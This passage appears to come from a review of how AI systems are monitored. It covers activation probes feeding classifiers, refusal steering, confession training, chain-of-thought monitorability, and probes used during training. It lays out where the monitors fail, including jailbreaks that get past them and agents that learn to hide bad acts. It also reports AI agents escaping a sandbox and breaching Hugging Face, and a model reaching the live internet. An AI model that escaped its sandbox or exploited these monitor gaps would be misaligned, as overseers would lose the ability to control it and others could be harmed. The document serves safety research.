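The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. If a harmful exchange has just two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, the first gets less than 1% of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in its training loss. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the probe's most confident false alarm, the mistake that would wrongly block an answer.

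The probe adds very little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

The full system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 exchanges the probe passed on. The paper compares four systems and gives each one's compute use as a percentage of the earlier design's.

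| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found only a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the probe system were no more robust than the third system in the table, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about half the time. The probe system also refuses slightly more real traffic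 than the two systems above it.

The experiments provide some evidence about how independent the monitors are. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different monitors ranked about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get harmful answers. The Haiku classifier's ranking agreed more with a second external classifier's than with the probe's. Pairing the Haiku classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the second external classifier. A monitor that reads the agent's activations can therefore catch attacks that another monitor reading the text misses.

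The probe may not be independent of the agent it reads. It read Claude Sonnet 4, and most of its training labels came from a classifier that Anthropic had also built from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers got similar results with labels from their original data, so the choice of labels may not matter much. But if Claude fails to represent a concept, that concept would be missing from the activations whatever the labels were. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

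### Google DeepMind's probes in unfamiliar conditions

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes in more detail how probes fail. Its probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid here because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

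The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on short prompts, although users can send Gemini prompts of up to a million tokens. Training on long prompts was possible but cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on kinds of prompts missing from the training data.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. The researchers' preferred probe first passes each token's activation through a small network, which gives it a value $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. It then takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

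$$\text{score} = \max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The probe does this with ten sets of weights, much like the heads in an attention block. The highest average doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer, so a probe trained on short prompts is more likely to work on long ones. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

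| Test | Averaging probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short harmful prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, long harmful prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, harmful conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
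| Misses, jailbreaks generated by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe looks adequate on short prompts but is useless on long harmful ones, though it uses the same activations as the preferred probe. The activations contained the information, but the averaging probe combined it badly. A poor result from a probe is therefore weak evidence of what the agent represents.

The preferred probe missed far more harmful conversations and far more generated jailbreaks than Gemini did, and no method was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They chose each probe from 100 training runs with different random starting points, which helped much less than improving the architecture.

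Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% is high if attacks are rare. Suppose one short prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million prompts, the preferred probe would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 80 would be real. Both companies therefore use a probe to choose which cases to examine more closely. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash. The uncertainty ranges for the errors overlap considerably, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

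Both systems protect against users who want the model to do something harmful. The guarded model isn't trained against the probe, so training doesn't push it to evade the probe. The results are good evidence that a separately trained monitor can use an agent's internals with little compute, but weaker evidence about an agent whose own training would reward it for a bad act.

### A separate detector for the agent's own refusal

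A probe only detects a problem, so another component has to respond. Both companies can block an answer from outside the model, but a detector could also switch on a restraint the model has already learned. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built such a system in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* and tested it mainly on Falcon-Mamba, which passes information from token to token through a running state instead of attention.

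A linear probe reads the activations once, after the user's prompt. If the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the system adds the model's refusal direction $\hat{u}$ to the output $y$ of selected layers for the whole answer:

$$y' = \begin{cases} y + \alpha \hat{u} & \text{if } p_{\text{harm}} > \theta \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The restraint is off by default and combines a separately trained detector with a restraining direction that comes from the agent's own training. The detector uses a different direction, which detected harm well but did not produce refusals when the researchers amplified it. This fits the earlier finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

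On one kind of jailbreak, the system cut the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. It also lowered the rate on two transformers, a recurrent model and a hybrid. When attackers adapted to the defence, the detector on Falcon-Mamba still flagged all 100 prompts, but the same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a much simpler rule, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. It worked just as well, so routing the alarm through the model's learned refusal adds no protection. The fixed refusal looks like the better choice because it would still work if later training changed the refusal direction.

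The experiment is more useful for what it suggests about moving a monitor between models. A probe normally works only on the model whose activations it learned from, so developers need a new one for each model. Bosco and Srinivasan found that rotating one model's activation space aligned it with another's well enough for a harm detector trained on one to work on the other. When they had few labelled examples for Falcon-Mamba, a detector transferred from Llama had a detection rate for harmful prompts 11.4 percentage points higher than one trained on those examples alone, with a false alarm rate of 5% for both.

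### Confessions with their own reward

None of these detectors changes the agent's weights. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI instead trained the agent itself to act as a monitor, using a method they call confessions. After its answer, the model writes a report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. Training rewards the report's honesty separately from the answer.

The separation changes what the agent learns. In the earlier alarm-penalty example, the pressure on the monitor's sensitivity was $-2q$, where $q$ is how often the agent acts badly. Suppose instead that a bad act earns 1 whether or not the agent admits it, and that an honest report earns an extra 0.5. The pressure is then $+0.5q$, so the agent learns to admit the act.

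The drawback is that the agent is not penalized for acting badly. If developers lowered the answer's reward based on the confession, they would deter bad behavior but also bring back the incentive to hide it. The confession also comes after the answer, so it can monitor the agent but not restrain it unless something holds the answer back until the confession is ready.

The reward for honesty is only as accurate as the grader's knowledge of what happened. If the grader believes a false report, training rewards it, which is the problem of the two reporters again. The report also comes from the same weights as the answer, so training on answers can still change the report indirectly.

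Khullar and colleagues found that monitors were lenient when the format implicitly treated the action as the monitor's own, and they mention confessions as an example of this kind of monitoring. Rewarding honest reports might correct the bias, but they didn't test a model trained that way. Fine-tuning a model to correct itself made it restart more often but didn't improve its corrections, so developers should check whether training makes confessions more accurate or only more frequent.

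### Chains of thought and automated graders

A separate monitor can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes before it answers, although the agent's own weights produce that text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. It warns that this advantage may not survive changes in how developers train models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, likewise called the ability to monitor this reasoning fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

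Penalising an agent through its monitor can make the monitor less informative. In September 2026, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI's stated practice was to keep chains of thought from the automated graders that help set rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the graders couldn't reward the model for how its reasoning looked. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some pressure remains because rewards for the answer still change the weights that produce the reasoning.

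OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally been shown chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. This is reassuring about those training runs, but it doesn't show that heavier or more direct grading would be safe.

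*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says it measures this during training and before deployment. These measurements can reveal a decline in monitorability that the alarm rate alone would not show.

OpenAI also uses activation probes on models that are still in training. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes are the first of several layers of monitoring. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether a person should step in. When a model reached the live internet in September 2026, this system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

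OpenAI also ran the new monitors on its records of the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a weaker test than the September incident, because OpenAI built the expanded system after July and knew what it needed to catch.

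Monitoring a model in training is harder than monitoring a finished one. The model's weights keep changing, so a probe can become less accurate even if no reward depends on the probe. Even without a penalty, developers who discard every run that sets off an alarm select for models that don't set it off, whatever the reason. This selection is much weaker than a gradient because it acts on a few runs instead of every update.

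### Comparing the arrangements

None of these studies compares jointly and separately trained monitors for the same agent. The closest experiments are with robots, where a safety critic worked better as a separate gate than as a term in the agent's objective. For language models, the comparison has to combine results from different models, tasks and kinds of error.

| Arrangement | Access to the agent's internals | Independence | What training can do | Known failures |
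|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its work in the same conversation | Only what reaches its answer | Same weights and same context | Any training of the agent also changes the monitor | Leniency towards its own actions, especially bad ones |
| The same model reviews the work in a new conversation | None; it reads the text | Same weights, new context | Any training of the agent also changes the monitor | Errors that the model can't recognise in anyone's work |
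| The agent writes a confession with its own reward | Only what reaches the report | Same weights and context, separate reward | Can make reports more honest where graders know the truth | Rewards false reports that the grader believes |
| A separate model reads the chain of thought | Only the reasoning that the agent writes down | Separate reader, but the agent supplies the evidence | Grading the reasoning can make it less informative | Misses whatever the reasoning leaves out |
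| A probe reads a frozen agent | Direct | Separate training, shared representations | Nothing while the agent stays frozen; later updates can make the probe outdated | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt; many false alarms when attacks are rare |
| A separate classifier reads the text | None | Greatest when its model and data differ from the agent's | Changes only the classifier, unless its alarms affect the agent's reward | High cost; errors in common with similar classifiers |
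| A probe passes suspicious cases to a classifier | Direct for the probe, none for the classifier | Their errors overlap less than those of two classifiers | Same as for the probe and the classifier | Harmful cases that the probe never passes on |
| A probe switches on the agent's refusal direction | Direct, for both reading and steering | Separate detector, but the agent's own restraint | Later updates can weaken the detector or the restraint | No protection when the detector misses; no better than a fixed refusal |
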